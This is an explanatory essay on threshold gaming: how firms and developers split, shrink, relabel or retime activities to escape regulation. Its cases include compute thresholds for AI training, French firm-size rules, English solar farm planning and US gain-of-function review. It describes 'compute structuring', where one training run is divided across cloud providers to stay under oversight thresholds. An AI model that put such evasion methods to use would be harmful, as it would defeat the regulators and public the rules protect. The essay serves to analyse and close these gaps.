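# Threshold gaming: how regulated projects and AI compute are split or relabelled to avoid oversight

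## What is threshold gaming?

Threshold gaming is the practice of arranging or describing an activity so that it falls outside a rule while its risk stays much the same. A threshold is the point at which a rule starts to apply, and it can be set by a quantity or by a definition. For example, a factory might store slightly less of a dangerous chemical than the amount that requires a permit, or a laboratory might run an experiment that does not match any entry on a list of hazardous research. Crossing a threshold is a trigger, which means it brings a duty into force, such as a duty to notify a regulator or run safety tests.

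People have long gamed thresholds in tax and finance, where lawyers call the broader practice regulatory arbitrage. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Threshold gaming works in much the same way, but exploits the gap between an activity's risk and its legal treatment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It catalogues only cases that follow the letter of the law, go against its intent and benefit those involved. Threshold gaming is somewhat broader because it also includes lying about an activity to escape a rule.

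### Why regulators draw lines

No regulator has the staff to examine every activity and judge its danger case by case. A threshold on a measurable quantity is easy to apply, and a firm can tell before it spends any money whether the rule will cover it.

Thresholds also let regulators exempt small actors. A safety report takes nearly as long to write for a company of ten people as for a company of ten thousand, and the smaller company usually has less capacity to do harm. *Does Size Matter* (Bradford) explains that some exemptions depend on the size of the firm, in assets or employees, and others on the size of the transaction. Both kinds can be exploited, because owners can split a firm and traders can split a deal. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2019) notes that exempt firms may also cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption itself draws harmful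 activity to them.

Economists have mixed views on thresholds for this reason. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a study of tax rules that jump at a threshold, concludes that such jumps leave society worse off unless they save administrative cost or make the tax easier to notice. A tax can rise gradually instead, but a firm either files a safety report or does not, so duties of that kind need a threshold somewhere.

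Most thresholds measure a stand-in for risk. Regulators can't measure future harm directly, so they use something related that they can observe, such as operations, money, litres or membership of a listed category. Slemrod calls the equivalent in taxation "surrogate tax bases". For example, a government may want to tax a gain as it builds up, but it taxes the sale of the asset instead because a sale is easy to see. The owner can then postpone the sale and keep the gain. Wherever people can change the stand-in without changing the risk, the measure can fall while the risk stays the same.

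Regulators soften this by using a crude measure only as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and conducts a fuller study only if it does. The fuller study identifies harmless cases above the threshold, but regulators miss dangerous cases below it because they don't examine them further.

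### Training compute as a stand-in

For AI models, the usual stand-in is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training uses arithmetic to adjust those numbers repeatedly, as the model works through its data, until its predictions improve. Developers count training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers in a computer.

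The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) give an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. The total is the same whether a developer uses a thousand chips for one week or a hundred chips for ten.

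Compute became a proxy for what a model can do because of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. As developers train with more compute, the model's prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly. Smaller errors tend to go with greater ability at practical tasks, and a more able model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it fails where people rely on it. Heim and Koessler also give practical reasons for using compute. It is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also tracks spending, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms.

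Heim and Koessler themselves stress that each link in that chain is loose. A model's errors may shrink smoothly while its abilities improve suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until larger versions suddenly improved. Risk can also be high where compute is low, which is a limit of the measure rather than a result of gaming. MegaSyn, a specialised tool for designing drug molecules, normally avoids toxic ones. When researchers reversed that goal, the tool needed less than six hours to produce tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, finds that the link between compute and capability has weakened as training methods have changed, but still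 calls compute the best available proxy before a model's release.

Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it ordinarily gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. Their argument holds for a fixed design and training method, but it is less secure when the developer can change the method. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that building on an existing model can reduce the compute needed for comparable capabilities by a factor of up to about ten. Developers can also shift compute from training to the later stage when the finished model answers users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of extra compute at that stage as widespread among developers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not cover it. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training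 threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless enough to ignore.

### Five moves

Slemrod divides the lines drawn in tax law into those based on a quantity and those based on a characteristic, and sorts the characteristics by what happened, who did it, where and when. The ways of avoiding a rule fall into the same categories. Suppose any company that holds more than 1,000 litres of a toxic solvent on a site at the end of the year needs a permit and an inspection, and one company holds 1,050 litres.

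It can shrink to just below the line by draining off 60 litres. The permit is no longer necessary, and a leak would poison the same stream. (A cut from 5,000 litres to 990 would be another matter, and there is no formula for the point between the two at which the risk has really changed.)

Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. Here the company sets up a subsidiary, and the two firms own 525 litres each in the same shed. Slemrod repeats a story from Jerusalem, where larger flats are taxed at a higher rate per square metre, that some buyers take two small adjoining flats and knock down the wall between them to keep the lower rate. In AI, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one training run into several smaller workloads and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers.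 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting payments to get round money-laundering rules. Better training methods have made compute structuring more feasible, though *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain.

Relabelling means describing an unchanged activity as something the rule does not cover. If the rule exempts cleaning products, for example, the company can paint "cleaning fluid" on the drums. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which used a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year for "research". Often people alter the activity a little to make the new label fit. Slemrod reports that Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and manufacturers responded with a three-wheeled motorcycle whose long rear benches seated up to eight passengers. Yew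 and colleagues also describe a less clear case, in which seed producers bred crops using radiation and chemicals, methods that fell outside the European rules on genetic modification. Whether this was gaming depends on whether the resulting crops carried the same risks as genetically modified ones.

The company might instead move the solvent to a body or country that the rule does not cover, for example by renting a warehouse upstream, just across the border. Online businesses have long tried something similar with servers. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

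Finally, the company can change the timing, by running its tank down on 30 December and refilling it on 2 January. Wall Street firms had paid about a third of bonuses at the end of the year and two-thirds at the start of the next, but they reversed the proportions when the top rate of US income tax rose between 1992 and 1993. Slemrod reads the tax evidence as showing that people change the timing of a transaction most readily, its accounting or legal form less readily, and their real behaviour, such as how much they work or save, least of all. If people respond to safety rules in the same order, they will change dates and labels well before they change the underlying work.

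### Four cases that look alike

From outside, a regulator sees only a company without a permit. Four quite different histories can produce that picture, and three questions separate them.

| Case | Did the risk change? | Was the record true? | What reason did people write down at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction in risk | Yes, it fell | Yes | Any reason will do |
| Lawful restructuring | No | Yes | Escaping the rule, if this is gaming |
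| False statement | No | No, and its author knew | Often a cover story that other papers contradict |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes on the facts, wrong on the category | A reasonable reading of an unclear definition |

Suppose the company adopts a process that needs only 200 litres. The danger has fallen, which is what the regulator wanted. That settles this case, even if the manager's only motive was to avoid inspections.

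With the subsidiary in the same shed, the risk is unchanged, though every document is accurate. US tax law covers similar arrangements. The IRS's *25.1.1 Overview/Definitions* (2021), part of the US tax agency's fraud handbook, treats avoidance as lawful planning without concealment or misrepresentation. However, *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, by Preng, Webber and Vasquez, explains that under the economic substance doctrine the government can disregard a transaction that technically complies with the tax code, unless it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose apart from tax. The matching questions for a safety rule are whether the risk changed and what reason people had apart from escaping the rule.

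The telecommunications group Liberty Global admitted that three steps of a tax plan neither changed its economic position in a meaningful way nor served any substantial non-tax purpose, and a US federal appeals court held it to those admissions (Tenth Circuit, 2026). Regulators seldom get such plain admissions. Lawfulness also depends on how the legislature wrote the rule, since some rules allow splitting and others make it an offence. The IRS handbook, for example, lists "structuring" among the ways of evading the duty to report large cash payments.

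A false statement is simpler to define, because it depends on whether the record was true and whether its author knew it was not. The company might, for example, hold 1,050 litres but write 900 in the register. Proving a false statement is harder. The IRS handbook warns that suspicious signs, such as documents that look altered, do not by themselves establish fraud. Investigators need evidence of a deliberate act of deceit or concealment.

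Now suppose the rule does not make clear whether a diluted solvent counts. The safety officer decides it does not and files a note explaining why, but a year later the regulator disagrees. The staff manual of HMRC, the British tax authority, covers this kind of disagreement. *CH81110* sorts inaccuracies into those that people make despite reasonable care, careless ones, deliberate ones, and deliberate ones that they also conceal. Under *CH81130*, a person owes no penalty for a view they reasonably believed was correct, even if HMRC later rejects it. The officer's note is the best evidence of good faith, provided it states the facts accurately and was written at the time of the decision.

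The reason on file also separates gaming from ordinary efficiency, which matters a great deal in AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training budget. A developer who adopts such an algorithm to save money may end up below a threshold with a model as capable as last year's regulated ones. The risk has not fallen, but the developer has kept a true record and has not gamed the rule. The remedy is to redraw the outdated threshold. Another developer might choose the same algorithm and training budget to stay unregulated, and the two models would be indistinguishable. Regulators could use a planning memo from before the training run to distinguish the two motives, and such a memo is much better evidence than an explanation the company writes after the regulator's first letter.

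## Why do people stop just below a threshold, and how is it measured?

Many rules impose much of their burden at a single threshold. In France, for example, a firm takes on a long list of duties when it reaches 50 employees. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. In an ordinary income tax with rising brackets, a person who earns one pound over a threshold pays the higher rate only on that pound. This is called a kink, and it gives people much less reason to stay just below the threshold.

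Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied income thresholds in Pakistan above which a higher tax rate applied to a person's whole income. In an invented example, the rate rises from 5% to 6% above 100,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone who earns 100,500 keeps only 94,470 and would have to earn about 101,064 to keep 95,000. Nobody who understands the schedule has a reason to earn an amount between 100,000 and 101,064. Some people who would have earned rather more than 101,064 also cut their income to the threshold, because the little extra they would keep isn't worth the extra work. The one who would otherwise have earned the most is the marginal buncher, who is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and earning more at the higher rate.

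The same reasoning applies to a developer planning a training run. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenfold cut in compute costs the developer $100 million, that the loss grows with the logarithm of the cut, and that any run above the threshold brings $20 million in compliance costs. Cutting a run from *x* times the threshold down to the threshold then costs the developer 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(*x*) million dollars. The developer gains by cutting if this loss is less than $20 million, which is true when *x* is below 10<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.6.

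| Planned run, as a multiple of the threshold | Loss from cutting back | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $4 million | $20 million | Cut back |
| 1.3 | $11 million | $20 million | Cut back |
| 1.6 | $20 million | $20 million | About equal |
| 2 | $30 million | $20 million | Comply |
| 10 | $100 million | $20 million | Comply |

Developers shrink every run planned at up to 1.6 times the threshold to fit under it, so nobody trains a model just above it. This is threshold gaming only if the developer makes up the difference by a method the rule doesn't count. Such methods also make cutting back cheaper, so more developers do it. If the methods recover half of the lost value, a tenfold cut costs only $50 million, and developers shrink runs planned at up to 2.5 times the threshold.

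The answer also depends on how the loss is assumed to grow as a run is cut. A developer who has already picked the most profitable size loses almost nothing by trimming one per cent, so the real loss may at first grow more slowly than a logarithm. If it grew with the square of the logarithm, then under the original figures of $100 million and $20 million, developers would cut runs of up to 2.8 times the threshold to get below it.

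### Estimating bunching

To measure bunching, researchers estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold. They sort the cases into narrow bins by size and plot the number in each. They fit a smooth curve, leaving out the bins near the threshold because the rule may have distorted them. They extend the curve across the gap and compare it with the real counts. If people have moved from above the threshold to below it, there will be more cases than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it, and the excess will roughly equal the shortfall.

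For example, suppose the curve implies 40 firms at each size around 50 employees, but there are 120 more firms with 45 to 49 employees than it implies. Dividing 120 by 40 gives three, so the extra firms are probably those that would otherwise have had 50, 51 or 52 employees. An economist can then infer the cost of the rule, which must have been just large enough to keep a firm that wanted 52 employees below 50.

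That calculation assumes that everybody responds, and many people don't. Kleven and Waseem measured how many by looking at the range just above each notch where a taxpayer is plainly worse off, which would be empty if everyone responded. In the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan between 2006 and 2008, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in that range had stayed there. Taxpayers who had filed before were less likely to be in it, which suggests that some new filers did not understand the schedule. If half the firms in the invented example were equally unresponsive, the same 120 extra firms would have to come from six sizes instead of three, and the rule would be more costly than it first appeared.

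Bunching tends to be strongest where people report the number themselves. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at the first kink of the US Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can account for this pattern. In Pakistan, too, the self-employed bunched more than wage earners. Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' taxable income with the wages their employers reported, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real and the rest came from reporting.

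Their data also show apparent relabelling. Pakistan taxed people more heavily if more than half their income came from self-employment, and unusually many taxpayers had a share just under half. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose a new schedule with kinks in place of notches, and the bunching at the old notches disappeared. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the bunching, rather than something unrelated such as a liking for round numbers.

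A simpler test asks only whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, compares it to checking whether a waiting room is oddly crowded after patients learn that people in that room will get the real drug. The test also starts with a histogram of narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold. It then smooths the bins on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the threshold, and estimates the height of the distribution as it approaches from the left and from the right. The result is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights:

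θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

A θ of zero means no jump, and a θ of about −0.69 means the number of cases halves at the threshold. McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote in the United States. He found no significant jump at 50% in elections to the House of Representatives, where nobody can control the count precisely. He did find a large jump in votes on bills inside the House, where members know each other's positions and can make deals.

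The test can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers mark some pupils down so that they have to attend summer school and mark an equal number up so that they can skip it, which leaves the distribution smooth. Small samples are a more common problem. Fitzgerald (2024) re-examined 45 such tests from 36 publications and found that in over 44% of them the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the threshold. A regulator who finds no significant bunching may have too little data to detect it.

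### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect of these rules using tax returns from about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007. Their main results are for manufacturing in 2000.

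In most countries the number of firms falls steadily with size, following a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In the French tax data, the line bulges from about 46 to 49 employees, dips until about 59, and then continues at a lower level. From this shape, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost a firm above the threshold the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall, and at 1.3% if wages adjust freely.

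Firms also seemed reluctant to grow past 49 workers. About 12% of firms were at exactly that size two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Investment per worker and hours per worker both rose just below the threshold, as though managers were getting more work done without hiring. Splitting seems to explain part of the break at 50, which was smaller when the economists grouped subsidiaries together. *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (2017) lists splitting among the ways that firms avoid the rules. However, firms with no parent or subsidiaries showed the break too, so splitting can't explain all of it.

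There are strong reasons to think that lying about headcount was a major factor in the spike of French firms at 49 employees. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the headcount that firms declared on their tax returns with one rebuilt from social security records, which list every employee and are much harder to falsify. Using the same definition of size, they found no spike at 49 in the rebuilt figures. Garicano and colleagues had earlier doubted that lying was a major factor, because employers faced heavy fines and the state had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees.

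Firms often get their headcount wrong, and at most sizes about half of them declared too few workers. At the 50-worker threshold, the share rose to about 70%. Under-reporting by exactly one worker jumped among firms that really had 50, under-reporting by two jumped among firms that had 51, and so on, always by the number that brought the declared figure to 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, considered whether noise in the social security figures could explain this. Noise would also have produced a matching spike of firms with 48 workers that seemed to over-report by one, and there was no such spike.

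Misreporting was easy because the tax office did not generally use the headcount to calculate tax, so it had little reason to check it. Most of the duties legally depended on the full-time equivalent workforce, which only the employer had the information to work out. Trade unions and staff could see only the published headcount, so firms escaped these duties by understating it, even though it had no legal force for them. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but hardly changed when the full-time equivalent workforce reached 50.

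Some disputes over size were probably honest. In one case that reached France's highest civil court, the works council's auditor calculated the firm's workforce for November 2004 as 50.31, while the employer's auditor calculated it as 49.98. The court accepted the higher figure.

The newer findings also weaken the evidence for a real response. If a firm with 54 workers declares 49, its investment per declared worker looks 10% higher than it is, as does any other figure divided by declared headcount. Firms just below the threshold often declared the same size two years running, but their rebuilt headcounts grew on average about as fast as those of firms just above it. Garicano and colleagues had tried social security data themselves and found a fainter break. They considered their cost estimate robust because it rests mainly on the lower number of firms at all sizes above 50 and less on the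 spike at 49. Askenazy and colleagues found slight signs of an effect on real size and do not claim that the rules cost nothing, but the spike seems to reflect mostly the headcounts firms declare rather than their real size.

### English solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

In England, the Planning Act 2008 treated any solar farm of more than 50 megawatts (MW) as a nationally significant project. Its developer needed consent from a government minister through a longer and more expensive process, while local councils decided on smaller farms. Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade association, counted 174 solar farms in England built or planned at 49.9 MW and none proposed between 50 and 99.9 MW. The clustering below the threshold is clear from these counts alone, without fitting a curve.

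Projects large enough to justify the extra cost went ahead above the threshold, as the notch model predicts. The law firm BCLP's *Proposed planning policy for wind and solar farms* describes a cluster of projects at around 150 MW and concludes that the planning system was pushing developers either to scale down or to go large. A minister told Parliament, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025), that developers were artificially capping their projects and potentially wasting good sites and grid connections. The government considered the threshold outdated because better technology had raised the capacity of mid-sized farms above 50 MW. It is hard to call most of this gaming, because most of the developers had openly built smaller projects than they wanted.

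Some farms may have been smaller only by the official measure of capacity. Panels produce direct current, and inverters convert it to the alternating current that the grid uses. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it was unclear for years which of the two the threshold referred to, until the government settled on the combined capacity of the inverters. A farm can therefore have panels capable of more than 50 MW and still fall below the threshold if its inverters limit the output. In the Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312*, a member of the public asks about a farm declared at 49 MW with 205,656 panels, and suspects that the developer understated its capacity to avoid national review. Pinsent Masons cites a government estimate that a 50 MW farm needs 100,000 to 150,000 panels, but older panels were less powerful, so the panel count alone doesn't show that the capacity was understated.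 In the inspectorate's *Advice to Mr Grubb*, another enquirer describes a design with 16 inverters that add up to exactly 50 MW and a grid connection of 49.99 MW.

The government first proposed raising the threshold to 150 MW, as Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure planning order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold* reports, but settled on 100 MW. The change took effect on 31 December 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026). Frankham's *6 months on Opportunities and risks for medium utility scale solar developers* (2026) explains that local councils can now decide on projects between 50 and 100 MW, the range the industry had called the "solar dead zone".

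If the old threshold caused the bunching, new applications should spread out above 50 MW, and some should start to collect just under 100 MW. Six months is too short to tell, because developers planned many of the current projects and secured their grid connections under the old rule. For now, the Pakistani reform is better evidence of what happens when a government removes a notch.

### Limits of the method

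Bunching shows that a threshold has changed a group's behaviour or its paperwork, but not which members of the group responded. If a smooth curve implies 40 firms at 49 employees and there are 70, then 30 of them are probably there because of the rule, but any one of the 70 may have needed exactly 49 people. Bunching also doesn't reveal intent. A firm is counted at 49 whether its manager lied, stopped hiring or miscounted part-time staff. In France, separating real changes from changes on paper required a second, independent set of records.

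Some kinds of gaming don't produce a cluster just below the threshold. A firm of 50 employees that splits into two firms of 25 doesn't add to the number of firms with 49. An activity that its owner relabels or moves abroad may drop out of the data.

The method is weaker still for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, because only a few developers can afford the largest training runs, whereas the French studies covered many thousands of firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smooth curve implies three runs just below a threshold and researchers count five. Chance alone would produce five or more about 18% of the time. If the curve implied 300 and they counted 500, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

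The curve would be hard to draw for AI training runs because the largest ones keep growing, whereas the sizes of French firms follow much the same pattern every year. If legislators set a threshold near the size of the largest existing runs, few models will be above it at first, simply because hardly anyone has trained one that large yet.

Developers also don't publish the compute used for many leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Garicano and colleagues simulated how measurement error affects a distribution with a notch. With a typical error of about 15%, the bulge just below the threshold was still visible, but with an error of a factor of about 1.6 it almost vanished. Outside estimates of an undisclosed training run can easily be wrong by more than that.

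Regulators may not have better data. If the duty to report begins at the threshold, they receive no figures from developers just below it, where any bunching would occur. A regulator who suspects a developer of staying just below the threshold would learn more from the developer's planning documents and computing records than from a histogram.

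## How did research on dangerous pathogens fall outside special review?

From 2014, US officials used definitions to decide which experiments on dangerous viruses needed special review. Whether a project met a definition depended on a forecast of the experiment's results, and staff at the agency considering whether to fund the project were the first to make that forecast. Because the threshold was not a number, economists cannot detect avoidance by looking for a cluster of cases just below it.

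### The 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, and the policy debate concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. That debate began in 2011 and 2012, when researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 federal laboratories had serious lapses, including a forgotten store of live smallpox virus.

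On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two often fatal respiratory diseases. The pause covered any project that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. This was a very steep notch, because a small difference in what a project was expected to produce could decide whether it lost its federal money.

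Counts of the affected projects differ. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that NIH identified 21. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) gives 18, seven of which later received exemptions.

### The 2017 framework

In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO). The framework followed White House guidance addressed to all departments, but only HHS set up such a review.

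The framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one made by increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The pause had applied to three named groups of viruses and depended on an experiment's expected effects in mammals. The framework dropped the list and depended on effects in people, so an experiment expected to make a SARS virus more harmful in mice could fall under the pause but not the framework.

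The framework exempted some work regardless of its risk. It did not cover pathogens found in nature, surveillance work such as collecting and sequencing samples, or vaccine development and production, which can include making virus strains that multiply quickly. It also applied only to research that HHS funded.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, awarded most of the relevant grants. A NIAID programme officer read each proposal first and passed doubtful cases to a committee of NIAID staff and leaders. If the committee thought the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, NIAID referred it to a review group at HHS. The group weighed the risks against the benefits, considered whether a safer method would answer the same question, and made a recommendation, which NIAID could reject. The group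 could not review a project that NIAID had not referred.

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" had no settled meaning. One expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean more likely than not, and others could take it to mean certain. HHS officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation, but NIH officials considered the criteria well defined. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion".

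The choice of standard matters a great deal when the potential harm is very large. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 20% chance of producing an enhanced pandemic pathogen (these figures are invented). If the standard is "more likely than not", none of them needs review, yet the chance that at least one produces such a pathogen is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%.

For outside grants, the committee that controlled referral belonged to the institute that awarded the money, although the White House guidance had recommended keeping oversight separate from the office that proposes to fund the work. Committee members could act in good faith and still be inclined to see their own institute's projects as ordinary. GAO, however, did not list a lack of independence among the framework's faults.

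### Four referrals by 2025

By September 2022 the HHS group had reviewed three influenza proposals, all referred by NIAID. Two were older projects that the pause had stopped, and HHS approved them in 2018. The researchers changed the third so that it no longer involved enhanced pathogens, and NIH then funded it. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) counts four proposals reviewed by July 2025. Researchers had altered three of them to make them acceptable, and the other received no funding.

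This is a small number beside the 200 to 300 projects a year that NIH supported on agents and toxins listed as especially dangerous. The larger figure includes work that doesn't enhance a pathogen, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a referral rate. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, takes the low count as a sign that NIH referred too few projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that supporters of the existing rules take it as a sign that such research is rare and the rules are adequate.

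The count also can't show whether some researchers avoided review by rewording their proposals. NIAID's procedures allowed applicants to remove or modify the relevant experiments instead of going to HHS, and HHS published no figures on proposals that researchers withdrew after it received them. An auditor would need both versions of a proposal to tell whether a scientist had reduced the risk by dropping a dangerous experiment or had merely relabelled it.

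GAO had recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated". HHS had still not done so by December 2025.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-documented dispute concerns a grant that never reached the HHS group. In May 2014 NIAID awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would begin to infect people. The grant eventually totaled about $3.7 million. EcoHealth passed almost $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to NIH Re. EcoHealth* (2021). How NIAID classified the work is a separate question from where COVID-19 came from.

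In May 2016 EcoHealth sent NIAID its second-year progress report. The Wuhan laboratory had made hybrid viruses, which combine genetic material from different coronaviruses, and EcoHealth proposed to test them and make more. On 28 May two NIAID officials replied that the work might fall under the funding pause. They asked EcoHealth to say whether it did and give its reasons.

EcoHealth answered on 8 June that it considered it highly unlikely that the proposed MERS-like viruses could cause disease, according to the inspector general's report, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023). As a safeguard, EcoHealth also offered to stop the experiments at once if any hybrid grew much faster than expected, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next.

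*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the same advocacy group, U.S. Right to Know, describes emails that the group obtained through a lawsuit. In the June letter, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, disclosed that the Wuhan team had built the first two hybrids in September 2015, during the pause. He argued that the pause did not apply because these were "SARS-like" viruses rather than SARS itself, and nobody had shown that the main parent virus infected people. He cited one study suggesting that the hybrids would not be more harmful. He also cited a newer paper but did not mention its conclusion that the parent virus's group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

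The NIAID officer in charge of the grant summarised the proposal for more than a dozen colleagues on 30 June and asked whether they had any concerns. One branch chief wrote that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS-like ones, but was satisfied with EcoHealth's promise to stop. Several others replied that they had no concerns. A deputy division director asked whether the money was going to China and, after the decision had gone out, asked whether the Wuhan laboratory needed a separate safety approval. Colleagues decided it probably did not, without consulting the agency that regulates the most dangerous pathogens.

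On 7 July 2016, NIAID decided that the pause did not apply because it did not reasonably anticipate that the hybrids would be more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It made EcoHealth's safeguard a condition of the grant. In July 2018, NIAID reviewed the work again under the new framework and found that it fell outside that too. The terms for the fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus's growth exceeded that of the natural strains by more than one log (a factor of ten). Such a result could also send further research to HHS for review.

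The condition was in effect a second, numerical threshold. It also depended on self-reporting, since the Wuhan laboratory would measure the growth and EcoHealth would pass on the result. NIH officials told GAO that they had chosen growth as a warning sign because they lacked data on how harmful or transmissible these new viruses were. That was a sensible precaution, but it also shows that they applied the definition in a way that left the work outside the special review even though they did not know what the viruses would do.

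### The late report

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019, but NIH didn't receive it until 3 August 2021. EcoHealth claimed that NIH's online system had locked it out, according to the *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), a letter to NIH's acting director. The inspector general found that EcoHealth had started the report online in July 2019, but found no evidence that it had fully uploaded it then. HHS's grants policy required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days. NIH took nearly two years to do so, during which it also terminated, reinstated and suspended the grant.

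When the report arrived, NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded the tenfold limit. Mice infected with a hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with its parent. In October, NIH (2021) told Congress that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had violated the grant's terms by not reporting it right away.

EcoHealth disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. It also said it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report, though NIH could not establish whether both reports described the same experiment. The inspector general agreed with NIH that a routine progress report does not count as immediate notification, but NIH had never said how, or how quickly, a grantee should give such notice. The recommendation to define this is the only one of the audit's 15 that the HHS Office of Inspector General's tracking page still lists as open.

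Investigators also had trouble checking the work itself, because the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating after the COVID-19 outbreak and EcoHealth could not get the scientific records that NIH wanted. The *Letter to Fauci Re. EHA* (2022), sent to NIAID's director, says that EcoHealth had left a required clause out of its agreement with the institute. According to U.S. Right to Know, HHS suspended EcoHealth's grant in 2024 and in 2025 barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

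Republicans in Congress claimed that NIH's October 2021 letter proved the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, according to PolitiFact. In the letter, NIH acknowledged the result and the breach of the grant terms but repeated its view that the work was outside the framework. In the two official audits, GAO reported NIH's reasons to Congress without ruling on them, and the inspector general declined to judge the classification because it was a scientific question beyond the office's expertise.

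### Did the definition cover the work?

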